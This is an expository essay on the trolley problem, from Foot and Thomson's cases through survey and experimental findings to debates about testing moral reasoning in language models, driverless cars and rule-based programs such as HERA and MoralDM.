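# The trolley problem as a test of machine moral reasoning, and how people react to machines that argue about it

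## The trolley cases and what machines are asked about them

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may sacrifice one person to save several. It rests on two imagined cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the line, next to a very large man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Either way the choice is between one death and five, yet people tend to judge the two cases differently. The problem is to explain why they do, and to work out whether they are right.

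Philosophers wrote the trolley cases for one another, and psychologists later used them in experiments. More recently, researchers have posed them to rule-based programs, robots, and language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Other researchers show people a machine's answer, real or invented, and record their reactions.

### Foot's tram and Thomson's bystander

The trolley problem began as a few lines about a runaway tram in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot wanted to test the doctrine, which Catholic writers used to distinguish permissible operations on pregnant women from impermissible ones. She compared the driver of a tram, who can only steer from a narrow track where five men are working to another where there is one, with a judge facing rioters who will kill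 five hostages unless he frames an innocent man and has him executed. In both cases, killing one person would save five. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed an innocent man.

Her own explanation was that negative duties to refrain from injuring people are stricter than positive duties to help them. Nobody may commit murder to feed their starving children, for example, even though the duty to feed them is about as strict as a duty of aid can be. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would have to injure someone in order to help others. Foot did not conclude that this is wrong no matter how many lives are at stake. She wanted to show that someone can reject the Catholic principle without holding that it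 is always right to save the greater number.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Lillehammer's *The Trolley Problem* traces the footbridge case to the same paper, which also includes the case of a surgeon who could cut up one healthy person to save five patients who need organs.

Nine years later, Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, undermined Foot's answer by giving the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. A driver who does nothing kills five people, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die. If the bystander pulls the lever, he kills one person. So if killing one is worse than letting five die, he must not pull it, but Thomson was confident that he may. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it therefore cannot separate the switch case from the footbridge case,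 because the person who acts kills someone in both.

The distinction between killing and letting die may still carry some moral weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a reply from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who imagines five people on each track. If killing and letting die weighed the same, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the trolley, but clearly he must leave it on its current track.

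### Means, side effects and double effect

The principle that Foot was testing is the doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Its central idea is that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional wordings, which come to roughly the same four conditions:

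1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent produces the good one.
4. There is a reason grave enough, in proportion to the harm, for permitting the bad effect.

In the switch case, pulling a lever is morally indifferent in itself. The bystander wants the trolley off the main track, the death on the side track does nothing to help the five, and saving five lives is a grave reason. The footbridge case has the same grave reason but fails the third condition, because the man's body stops the trolley. To test for this, Thomson imagines that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander at the lever can still save the five, but the one on the bridge can't.

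Some theorists accept this as a solution, but Thomson challenged it with a case in which the side track loops back to the five, so that they survive only because the one man's body stops the trolley. He is needed to save them, just as the man on the bridge is. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, so she concluded that the bystander may still pull the lever.

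Foot had earlier objected with the opposite kind of case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect and would help nobody, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

There is also trouble over what counts as intending a death. Foot imagines potholers who dynamite a fat man stuck in the mouth of their cave and then plead that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. Someone who pushes the man off the footbridge could plead that he needed only the man's weight on the track. Defenders of the doctrine have to say which results are too close to the act for such a plea to work, and no proposal has won general agreement. (Programmers who write the doctrine as code have to settle the point somehow.)

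Thomson's 1985 answer appeals to rights. The bystander at the lever takes a threat that already exists and makes it fall on fewer people. Moving a trolley from one track to another does not in itself infringe anybody's rights, but toppling a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. She admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting threats should be a special exemption. In 2008 she changed her mind about the switch case. Most of us would not turn the trolley onto ourselves if we could, she argued, so we are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Philosophers therefore do not all agree on the "easy" half of the pair, and at least one distinguished philosopher has defended the view that a machine takes when it refuses to pull the lever.

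### What people answer

Researchers usually sort replies under two labels. Replies that accept the sacrifice because fewer people die are called utilitarian, after utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. Replies that reject the sacrifice, usually by appeal to a duty or a right, are called deontological. The labels describe only the answers, so a person can give a utilitarian answer without any utilitarian reasoning.

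In surveys from the 2000s, far more people accepted diverting the trolley than pushing someone into its path. The philosopher Peter Danielson (2015) cites a figure of 90% for diverting the trolley in the switch case. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues put a series of such dilemmas to people over the web in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). *To Push or Not to Push* (2015) reports that about 11% of them accepted the push, compared with 18% in a 2014 study by Kelman and Kreps.

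*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) draws on a much larger sample than the older surveys, with answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built to explore the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% in the footbridge case. The footbridge result is close to an even split, so the claim that most people reject the push fits the older surveys better than this one.

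Part of the gap may come from who answered. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who gave their details, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. Awad and colleagues cite separate evidence that younger generations accept the push more readily. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the rise. The older surveys tended to ask whether the act was permissible, while the website asked what the man "should" do, which is if anything a stricter standard.

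The order of the cases is much more consistent across countries than the percentages are. Switch ranked above loop, and loop above footbridge, in all 42 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, describes a separate project in which switch ranked above footbridge in all 45 countries.

The best-known explanation of the gap is the dual-process account of the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. On this account, a fast, automatic emotional reaction against certain ways of hurting people competes with a slower, deliberate weighing of harms and benefits. Pushing a man to his death triggers the emotional reaction strongly, but pulling a lever hardly triggers it, so people go by the number of lives saved. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) identifies two features that have a powerful effect in combination: the agent uses personal force, roughly meaning that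 he pushes the victim, and the harm is a means to his goal. Greene is suspicious of the first feature. If a friend rang from the trolley tracks asking for moral advice, you would not say that it depends on whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. Greene takes this as a reason to trust the intuition less. Thomson's account offers a possible reply, which is that shoving someone infringes one of his rights. But she thought it just as wrong to make the man fall by wobbling the handrail, without touching him. If people object less to wobbling the handrail than to shoving him, that supports Greene's account.

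### Three questions about machines

When a trolley case involves a machine, people ask at least three different questions, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

One question is what a machine should do in a trolley case. This is a question about design and policy, and it would arise even for a machine that did no reasoning, such as a train with a fixed rule in its controller. The verdicts people reach about the original trolley cases may not transfer to machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the bystander has no special duty towards anyone on the tracks, while a self-driving car may owe something to its passengers that it does not owe to other drivers, or to pedestrians who never accepted the risks of the road. People may also be unwilling to buy a car that would always sacrifice its owner to save a greater number.

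Another question is what a machine's answer shows about its reasoning. A lookup table with two entries, "lever: yes" and "push: no", would match the majority in the older surveys without any reasoning. Greene's account is about human emotions, so it cannot simply be applied to a program that gives the same two verdicts. People disagree about whether trolley cases can test moral reasoning at all.

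The last question is how the answer affects the people who hear it. Here the machine's inner workings may hardly matter, since an experimenter can write the answer in advance and attribute it to a robot. There is some reason to expect an effect, because Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorsed the sacrifice came across as less trustworthy and less attractive social partners. That research was about human speakers, and only experiments can settle whether listeners are as suspicious of a machine.

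### A driverless train

In 2009, Danielson's group at the University of British Columbia began the Robot Ethics Survey, an early attempt to ask the public the design question. One of its nine questions was whether a driverless train in the switch case should divert. Participants chose Yes, Neutral or No and had to support their choice with a reason, either their own or one written by someone else in their group.

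The 826 participants cast 307.7 votes for Yes, 309.8 for Neutral and 216.4 for No (the fractions arise because people could divide a vote among several reasons). So 37% favoured diverting, compared with the 90% that Danielson cites for a human bystander. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap because so many people chose the neutral option. Without the neutral votes, 59% chose Yes, which is still far below 90%. The result is odd in light of Foot's argument, because a train that steers itself is closer to her driver than to Thomson's bystander, and the driver has the stronger case for turning.

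The participants' written reasons explain some of this. A few gave the textbook arguments that the robot should minimise the loss of life, or that a programmed rule shouldn't put public safety above individual rights. But many participants rejected the dilemma. They wrote that the robot should stop the train, or that any competent engineer would have designed it to stop, and that the managers who let things get this far belonged in jail. Others blamed the people on the track. In one group of 90, the reason that the five "deserved to die" for walking there received almost 34 votes. The participant who wrote it had filed it under No, so a tally would count it as a deontological answer.

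A version with a human bystander helps show whether these reactions were specific to robots or whether people just dislike the question. Erik Thulin, a student in the group, gave it to 73 online workers on the same platform. Nearly half chose a reason in which the bystander throws the switch and also shouts a warning to the one man, so wishful thinking is not limited to cases about machines. However, nobody blamed the victims. Danielson suggests that putting a machine in charge shifts blame to the humans nearby, and he found more of this blame when he asked 92 students about a driverless car that accidentally kills a toddler. The most popular reasons blamed the parents, although one class mostly held that nobody could have done anything.

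He calls all this exploratory, which seems right. The participants were a convenience sample, and they could read earlier reasons before choosing, so a small group could settle on the same one. With a single group of 73, the absence of victim-blaming in the human version might be due to chance. The written reasons are more useful here than the percentages. Many of the people who withheld a Yes were asking for better brakes, so an engineer would be wrong to read the 37% as a public instruction to keep the train on course.

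## Whether a trolley answer can measure moral reasoning

Survey percentages are not much better for grading machines. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that a program earns no credit for ethics by answering that the trolley should be diverted, even if most people agree.

### The missing answer key

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) defines a benchmark as a set of problems plus a way of scoring the answers. An image-recognition program scores 85% if it labels 85% of the pictures correctly, and the score is meaningful because the pictures have correct labels. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that an ethics benchmark, likewise, is useful only if it contains the morally correct decision for each scenario.

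LaCroix argues that trolley cases can't meet that demand because philosophers designed them to be hard. He treats them as "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for stories that draw out a reaction. When two cases produce reactions that seem inconsistent, the philosopher looks for a difference between the cases that would explain them. The explanation applies only if people's intuitions are roughly as assumed, and it doesn't show that diverting the trolley is right or that pushing someone in front of it is wrong.

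Researchers who still want a score tend to use survey majorities as the standard, such as those from the Moral Machine website. Matching a majority shows that a program can predict average opinion, but concluding that the program acts ethically requires assuming that what most people prefer is right. LaCroix worries that a company could use such a score to advertise a car as ethical.

LaCroix grants that if there are no moral facts, average opinion is the best standard available, but argues that researchers should then call their scores measures of social acceptability, which they often don't.

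LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer is stronger than he needs. His argument works just as well if there is a right answer but nobody can establish it firmly enough to grade machines against it. Thomson changed her mind about the switch case, and she was plainly trying to get it right both times. LaCroix allows that if we knew utilitarianism to be correct, we could use dilemmas to check machines.

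The argument also doesn't apply to easy cases. If one person is on the main track and three are on the side track, pulling the lever is wrong on almost any view. The economist David Dickinson included scenarios like this in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), using a version of the game where the trolley destroys other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing people. A machine that pulled the lever in such a case would have made a mistake, and we can say so without settling the trolley problem.

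### Comparing pairs of cases

LaCroix's account of what dilemmas are for suggests a test that doesn't require agreement on the right answer. The tester changes one feature of a case and sees whether the machine's answer changes. If the machine accepts the sacrifice of one man in the switch case but refuses it when the side track loops back to the main track, that is some evidence that it responds to whether his death is needed to save the five. The tester can also change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, and check that the answer stays the same.

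Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, ran the second kind of check by putting the switch case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in several wordings. When the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", 14% of the replies were yes, and 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the scenario in full, every reply was yes. A researcher who had tried only the first wording might have concluded that the model had a moral objection to killing.

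Passing such checks would not show why a machine answers as it does. The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways at once (the push, the use of the man's body, the new threat to someone who was safe). A machine that separates them could be responding to any of these, so a tester has to vary them one at a time. The standard cases are also widely available online, and a language model could reproduce the familiar pattern from its training text, which is a reason to use new cases.

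A deeper difficulty is that consistency requires like answers to like cases, and people often disagree about whether two cases are alike. Nobody thinks the order of the options matters morally, but many people think it matters whether you push a man or pull a lever. A machine that gives the same answer to both might be admirably consistent, or it might be missing a moral difference. A machine could also be consistently callous. So I think the reply to LaCroix succeeds, but only for a narrower claim than the benchmarks make. Comparing answers to paired cases can show which features of a case affect the answers, but not whether those features should affect them.

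### What a utilitarian answer leaves open

Even if a test shows that a person reliably goes by the number of deaths, that is weak evidence that they care about everyone's good equally, as utilitarianism asks. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, gave 194 American online workers four dilemmas of the footbridge kind. Those who accepted more of the sacrifices were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits (0.29).

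Real utilitarians might also be relaxed about conventional rules, so a second study, with 283 people, looked for signs of impartial concern. Participants imagined getting a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in the developing world. Those who accepted more sacrifices tended to offer slightly less (r = −0.12), but the relation was not significant once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. Participants were also more willing to accept a sacrifice when it would benefit them personally, which should make no difference to an impartial judge.

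These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, so it would be silly to conclude that anyone who would push the man is a psychopath. But the lack of a positive link weakens the usual reading. If the answers expressed concern for everyone's good, the more generous participants should have given them more often.

Kahane argues that accepting the sacrifice requires setting aside only the rule against killing, which an egoist can do as easily as a utilitarian. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that people's answers depend on whether the victims are compatriots or foreigners, and relatives or strangers. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, he and his colleagues therefore treat impartial concern and permissiveness about harm as two separate dimensions. For instance, people who give a kidney to a stranger seem to have more empathic concern than others,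 whereas people with psychopathic traits have less.

The psychologist Paul Conway points out in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that philosophers who hold consequentialist views, on which only results matter, endorse sacrifices more often. So a sincere concern for the greater good is one way to arrive at that answer, but it doesn't follow that a given person, let alone a program, arrived at it that way.

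These findings don't justify diagnosing a language model with psychopathy, because correlations between human traits may not hold in software. But a trolley answer alone still can't show that a model has impartial concern. A test for that would also need questions on other subjects, such as aid to distant strangers or cases where the model or its owner stands to gain.

### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

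A trolley answer combines at least three things: how much someone cares about results, how much they care about the rule against killing, and how much they dislike intervening. Someone may accept the sacrifice because they care a lot about results or because they care little about the rule. In both standard cases the deontological answer is to do nothing, so someone who refuses may be following the rule or may simply dislike intervening. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a variant that separates following the rule from doing nothing. The man is already falling into the trolley's path, and you could grab his arm. Following the rule now means acting, and the five survive if you do nothing.

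The CNI model uses cases like this to estimate three quantities, each between 0 and 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). Participants see each dilemma in four versions. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director can give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the director can save the student by taking her out of quarantine, at the risk of spreading the virus, which again is either deadly or causes only cramps. So a norm forbids acting in the first pair of versions and requires it in the second, and within each pair acting has better results in one version and worse results in the other.

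The model treats an answer as a series of forks. With probability C, the consequences decide it. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person stays passive with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. When a norm forbids an act that has better results, as in the trolley cases, a person can end up acting in two ways: either the consequences decide, or nothing does and the person leans towards action. The chance of acting is therefore

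C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Take an answerer A with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. The chance that A accepts the sacrifice is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.44. Now take an answerer B with C = 0.44, N = 0 and I = 1. The chance is 0.44 + 0.56 × 1 × 0 = 0.44 again. Yet A gives norms considerable weight, while B gives them none and acts only when the results call for it. Following the same forks through the other three versions exposes the difference:

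| Version of the dilemma | Chance that A acts | Chance that B acts |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting has better results | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Norm forbids acting, acting has worse results | 0.14 | 0 |
| Norm requires acting, acting has better results | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Norm requires acting, acting has worse results | 0.49 | 0 |

Researchers estimate C, N and I by finding the values that best fit the observed share of people who act in each version. Among 702 Polish participants, C was more closely related to answers in the switch case, and N to answers in the footbridge case. The preference for inaction, I, was related only to the footbridge answers, but this result is less secure because I is a noisy measure. People's scores a month apart correlated at 0.41 for I, compared with more than 0.8 for C and N.

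The model describes patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them, so researchers can apply it to a machine without assuming that the machine has a mind. But this also means that a high C is not by itself a finding about reasoning. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the dual-process account, suggests that many psychologists overlook this distinction between answers and reasoning, and that by habitually labelling "do something" utilitarian and "do nothing" deontological, they accept the account's assumptions before testing them.

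### Real mice and real shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students at Ghent University a dilemma that looked real, unlike the imaginary ones discussed so far. Each student faced two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock.

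Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it. People were therefore more willing to redirect the harm in the laboratory than in the written scenario. This fits poorly with the dual-process account, under which seeing live animals should arouse more emotion and so lead more people to refuse.

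The students had also rated ten ordinary hypothetical dilemmas. Their ratings predicted what they would do about imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did about the real ones. They did predict how much doubt and discomfort the students felt over the real choice.

Only 12 students were certain that the shocks were a bluff, but on average the students were 55% sure of it. Bostyn and colleagues found the same results when they left out the sceptics, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable, so they clearly took the situation somewhat seriously. Still, many of them more or less half believed that the shocks were real when they made their choice.

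The statistics also drew criticism. Finding a significant link in one group but not the other does not show that the two links differ. The psychologists Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede that the study was too small to settle the matter. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that the experiment recorded what people did without asking what they thought was right. This matters because, in the studies that *Beyond Trolleyology* pools, people were less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable.

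Plunkett and Greene (2019) agree that hypothetical judgments cannot replace the study of real decisions. But they think the experiment rests on a misunderstanding of trolley dilemmas, which are meant to compare one person's reactions across cases rather than to rank people by how utilitarian they are. If so, the experiment is a weaker objection to comparing responses to paired dilemmas than to giving each person or machine a single utilitarian score.

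Later work has found a link between answers and conduct, though not a strong one. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants chose whether two people would receive a real, painful shock or a third person would receive it instead. Hypothetical answers predicted these choices "moderately", according to the paper's abstract, but Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson had 301 people play his game with the $1 bonuses four to five years after they had answered ordinary trolley questions. Those who had given consistently utilitarian answers were more likely to be consistently utilitarian in the game, though its stakes were far lower than the lives at stake in trolley questions.

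When participants in the shock studies faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. A simple consistency check would have marked them down, even though they had a good reason to switch.

### Do trolley cases help with driverless cars?

Driverless cars are the usual example of why a machine's trolley answers might matter, but philosophers disagree about whether the comparison holds. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids identify three differences between trolley cases and car crashes. First, the bystander makes a snap decision alone, whereas many people settle a car's programming in advance. Second, trolley cases set aside questions of moral and legal responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Third, the bystander knows who will die, but a car's programming must rely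 on probabilities.

In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases require a car that cannot avoid a collision but still has enough control to choose its victim, two assumptions that are hard to reconcile. He prefers to study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, where small choices about speed and caution add up over millions of journeys. He also thinks that citizens who disagree about morality need a political procedure to settle the rules for these situations, which a thought experiment cannot supply.

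A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits the critics' view, because the self-driving car failed well before anything like a moral dilemma arose. LaCroix recounts that the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. It had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and its software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

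In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling argues that trolley cases are useful even though real crashes rarely look like them, because they help us work out which facts are morally relevant. For example, a simplified case can help show whether it matters that a pedestrian never accepted the risk, and engineers can then take that into account when the outcomes are uncertain.

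The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The critics are right that a verdict about the trolley does not transfer directly to a car, but a case can still be useful without resembling a crash, as Keeling argues. His defence does not support certifying a car by its trolley answers, because working out which considerations matter is different from checking how a vehicle will behave.

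### What a good test would need

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. Three quarters compared the models' answers with a reference standard, the practice LaCroix attacks. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, and 7 used some form of moral Turing test, in which people judge machine and human answers without knowing which is which.

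Their alternative is to ask of a machine what we ask of one another in a society where people disagree: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across similar cases, and mistakes that are at least understandable. This is closer to testing moral competence, meaning that the machine reaches its judgments because of the morally relevant features of a case (researchers at Google DeepMind have made proposals with a similar aim). Together with the problems above, it suggests some requirements for a good test:

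1. It marks an answer wrong only where hardly any reasonable view would accept it, and otherwise reports agreement with the majority as just that.
2. It changes one feature at a time, tries several wordings, uses cases that are unlikely to be in the training text, and counts refusals separately.
3. It includes cases where the norm requires action and cases where acting makes things worse, so that passivity cannot pass for principle.
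4. It asks for reasons and checks whether they actually produced the verdict. None of the 69 studies did the second part.
5. It leaves the machine to notice what matters. Nearly all of the studies supplied neat scenarios with the relevant facts already picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work on the model's behalf.
6. If the conclusion is about how a machine will behave, the test observes it acting.

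## Programs that derive a verdict from written rules

For one kind of program, a programmer writes a moral principle in logic, describes the trolley case in the same notation, and has the computer work out whether the principle permits the act. Anyone can redo the steps by hand, so it is easy to check whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library by researchers in Germany and Denmark. They built it partly for Immanuel, a talking robot head. Its trolley models are small enough to follow in full. Wächter and Lindner (2018) had people discuss dilemmas with Immanuel in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, but a hidden experimenter chose the robot's lines.

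### What the programmer supplies

HERA cannot start from a story about a trolley. Somebody first has to translate the story into what Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, call a causal agency model. For the switch case, the model contains the following:

- The possible actions are throwing the switch and not throwing it.
- The consequences are that the one person dies and that the five die.
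- Two equations link actions to consequences. The one dies if the agent throws the switch, and the five die if the agent does not.
- The agent's intention in throwing the switch is to prevent the five deaths.
- Each outcome has a value: −1 if the one dies and +1 if he lives, −5 if the five die and +5 if they live. Throwing the switch is neutral in itself, so it gets 0.

The moral principle is a formula separate from this model. HERA checks whether the formula is true of the model, so a programmer can test the same description against several principles. Lindner and colleagues think this would suit a robot, which could pause and ask people what they think when its principles give different verdicts.

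### The switch and footbridge cases worked through

HERA's utilitarian rule adds up the values of each action's consequences and permits the action with the highest total. Throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = 4, and leaving it alone gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the rule permits throwing the switch and forbids leaving it alone.

Double effect takes more steps to apply, because HERA has to check whether the one death is a means of saving the five. It sets "the one dies" to false, keeps the switch thrown, and recalculates the consequences. The five still survive, because the equation for their deaths depends only on the switch. The one death is therefore a side effect, and double effect also permits throwing the switch.

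The 2017 paper has no footbridge case, but Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, model both cases in a version of the approach that can judge whole sequences of actions. Their footbridge model comes down to this:

- Pushing changes the man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". The push has a value of −1 in itself.
- When the trolley advances, the five die if the man is still on the bridge.
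- The man is worth +1 on the bridge and −1 dead on the track. The five are worth +5 alive and −5 dead.
- The agent's goal is that the five are alive.

Pushing the man gives −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, exactly the totals from the switch case. (The −1 for the push itself does not enter the sum, because this utilitarian rule counts only how things end up.) The utilitarian rule therefore treats the two cases alike, and requires the push. Double effect does not:

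| Condition of double effect | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | Met (value 0) | Not met (value −1) |
| The agent intends something good | Met | Met |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Met | Met |
| Nothing bad is a means to the goal | Met | Not met |
| The total value is positive | Met (4) | Met (4) |

To test whether the man's death is a means, the program deletes "the man becomes dead on the track" from the effects of pushing and runs the case again. This time he is still on the bridge when the trolley advances, so the five die. Saving the five depended on the deleted effect, which makes his death a means.

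The line that determines when the five die therefore separates the two cases. It refers to the switch in the switch case and to the man in the footbridge case. If a programmer changed the −1 for pushing to 0, double effect would still forbid the push, but for one reason instead of two.

Lindner and colleagues also tested some other rules on both cases. A rule against causing any harm forbids throwing the switch and pushing, but permits doing nothing. A stricter rule, based on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids letting avoidable harm happen. It forbids every option in both cases, including doing nothing, because whatever the agent does, somebody dies whom it could have saved.

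### How much depends on the description

"Dead on the track" combines two facts, that the man is on the track and that he is dead. Suppose a programmer records them separately, so that pushing the man puts him on the track and also kills him, and the trolley stops because he is there. If we delete only his death, he is alive on the track, the trolley still stops, and the five survive, so his death no longer counts as a means of saving them. With the push itself scored at 0, double effect now permits pushing him, although the story has not changed.

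In Philippa Foot's example, potholers who dynamite a fat man blocking their way out of a cave could claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this "problem of closeness" among the criticisms of double effect. The Freiburg model avoids the problem by never separating the man's death from his position. That may be sensible, but the programmers made that choice when they named the variable, and it does not follow from the logic.

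The numbers assigned to outcomes can also change a program's verdict. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) mention that one could score survival at 0 instead of +1 or +5, since the people on the track are alive to begin with. They say their findings do not depend on this choice, which is true of the rules they were comparing but not of HERA's double effect rule. If survival is worth 0, throwing the switch totals −1, and the agent no longer intends anything of positive value. Double effect then forbids throwing the switch, while the utilitarian rule still permits it because −1 is better than −5.

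A programmer can also enter a deontological verdict almost directly. HERA's simplest deontological rule forbids an act only if the act has a negative value in itself. Lindner and Möllney point out in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that this rule permits pulling the lever, although many textbooks claim that deontology forbids it. To get the textbook answer, the programmer gives pulling the lever a negative value. Lindner and Möllney conclude that a moral judgment depends on how someone conceives of the situation as well as on the principle, and I think their example shows this.

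HERA's verdicts also depend on how it defines a cause. Another of its test cases is an overloaded boat that will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. This resembles the footbridge case, but HERA's version of double effect permits it. That person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard does not count as a cause of their death.

There is some reason to treat the boat case differently. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find dilemmas like it easier than the switch case, where the one person would otherwise have lived, and the difficulty ratings in their preliminary study supported this. But under the same test of causation, someone who shoots a man just before a bomb would have killed him would not count as causing his death. More elaborate definitions of causation exist for such cases, but the 2017 version of HERA does not use them.

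### MoralDM

Some programs aim to predict what people will decide, rather than to apply a given principle. One is MoralDM, which Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues described in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). It has a utilitarian mode and a deontological mode. It uses the deontological mode when a choice involves a "sacred value", one that people refuse to trade off against others, as when an option would cause a death. In this mode the program gives less weight to numbers and prefers inaction, unless one option is better by an order of magnitude.

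In one scenario, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. MoralDM scores diverting the convoy at 900 and doing nothing at −900. Because deaths are involved, it treats these totals as roughly equal and does not divert the convoy, which is also what people in the original psychology study tended to choose.

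The published formula doesn't give this result. Even at its most lenient setting, it counts two totals as close only if they differ by no more than the size of the larger one, and 900 and −900 differ by 1,800. The program presumably did something slightly different from the published formula. Still, a reader can find the discrepancy, which is a point in favour of written rules.

In principle, MoralDM needs less hand-coding than HERA. It accepts scenarios in simplified English, translates them into logic with some human help, and uses 1.2 million stored facts about everyday things. But in a test with 12 scenarios, the researchers had to encode 8 by hand because the language system could not translate them.

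The program matched people's choices in 11 of those 12 scenarios, and in all 8 scenarios of another test. The perfect score is less informative, because people had chosen the option with the lower total in all 8 scenarios, so a one-line program that always picked the lower total would have matched them too. In the test with 12 scenarios, the written rules alone matched people's choices in 8, and MoralDM matched 3 more by analogy with cases it had already solved. However, it compares each new case with every old one, which *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, a paper on a later extension, calls computationally intractable for a store of knowledge on a human scale.

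### Proving that an act satisfies double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. Their trolley threatens two people rather than five. They give the prover the premise that the agent ought to save the two, and it derives that the agent intends to save them. It then finds that switching the trolley satisfies double effect and that pushing the man does not. Unlike the Freiburg model, this one does not mark pushing as bad in itself, so the two cases differ only on the condition about means.

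Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for a means is also broader than HERA's. HERA removes the man's death, whereas they remove every statement that mentions him. Without him, there is nobody to push, and the trolley kills the two. A programmer could get HERA to permit the push by recording the man's death and his position separately, but doing so would not change the result of this test. The test is also closer to Thomson's, in which we imagine that the one person vanishes.

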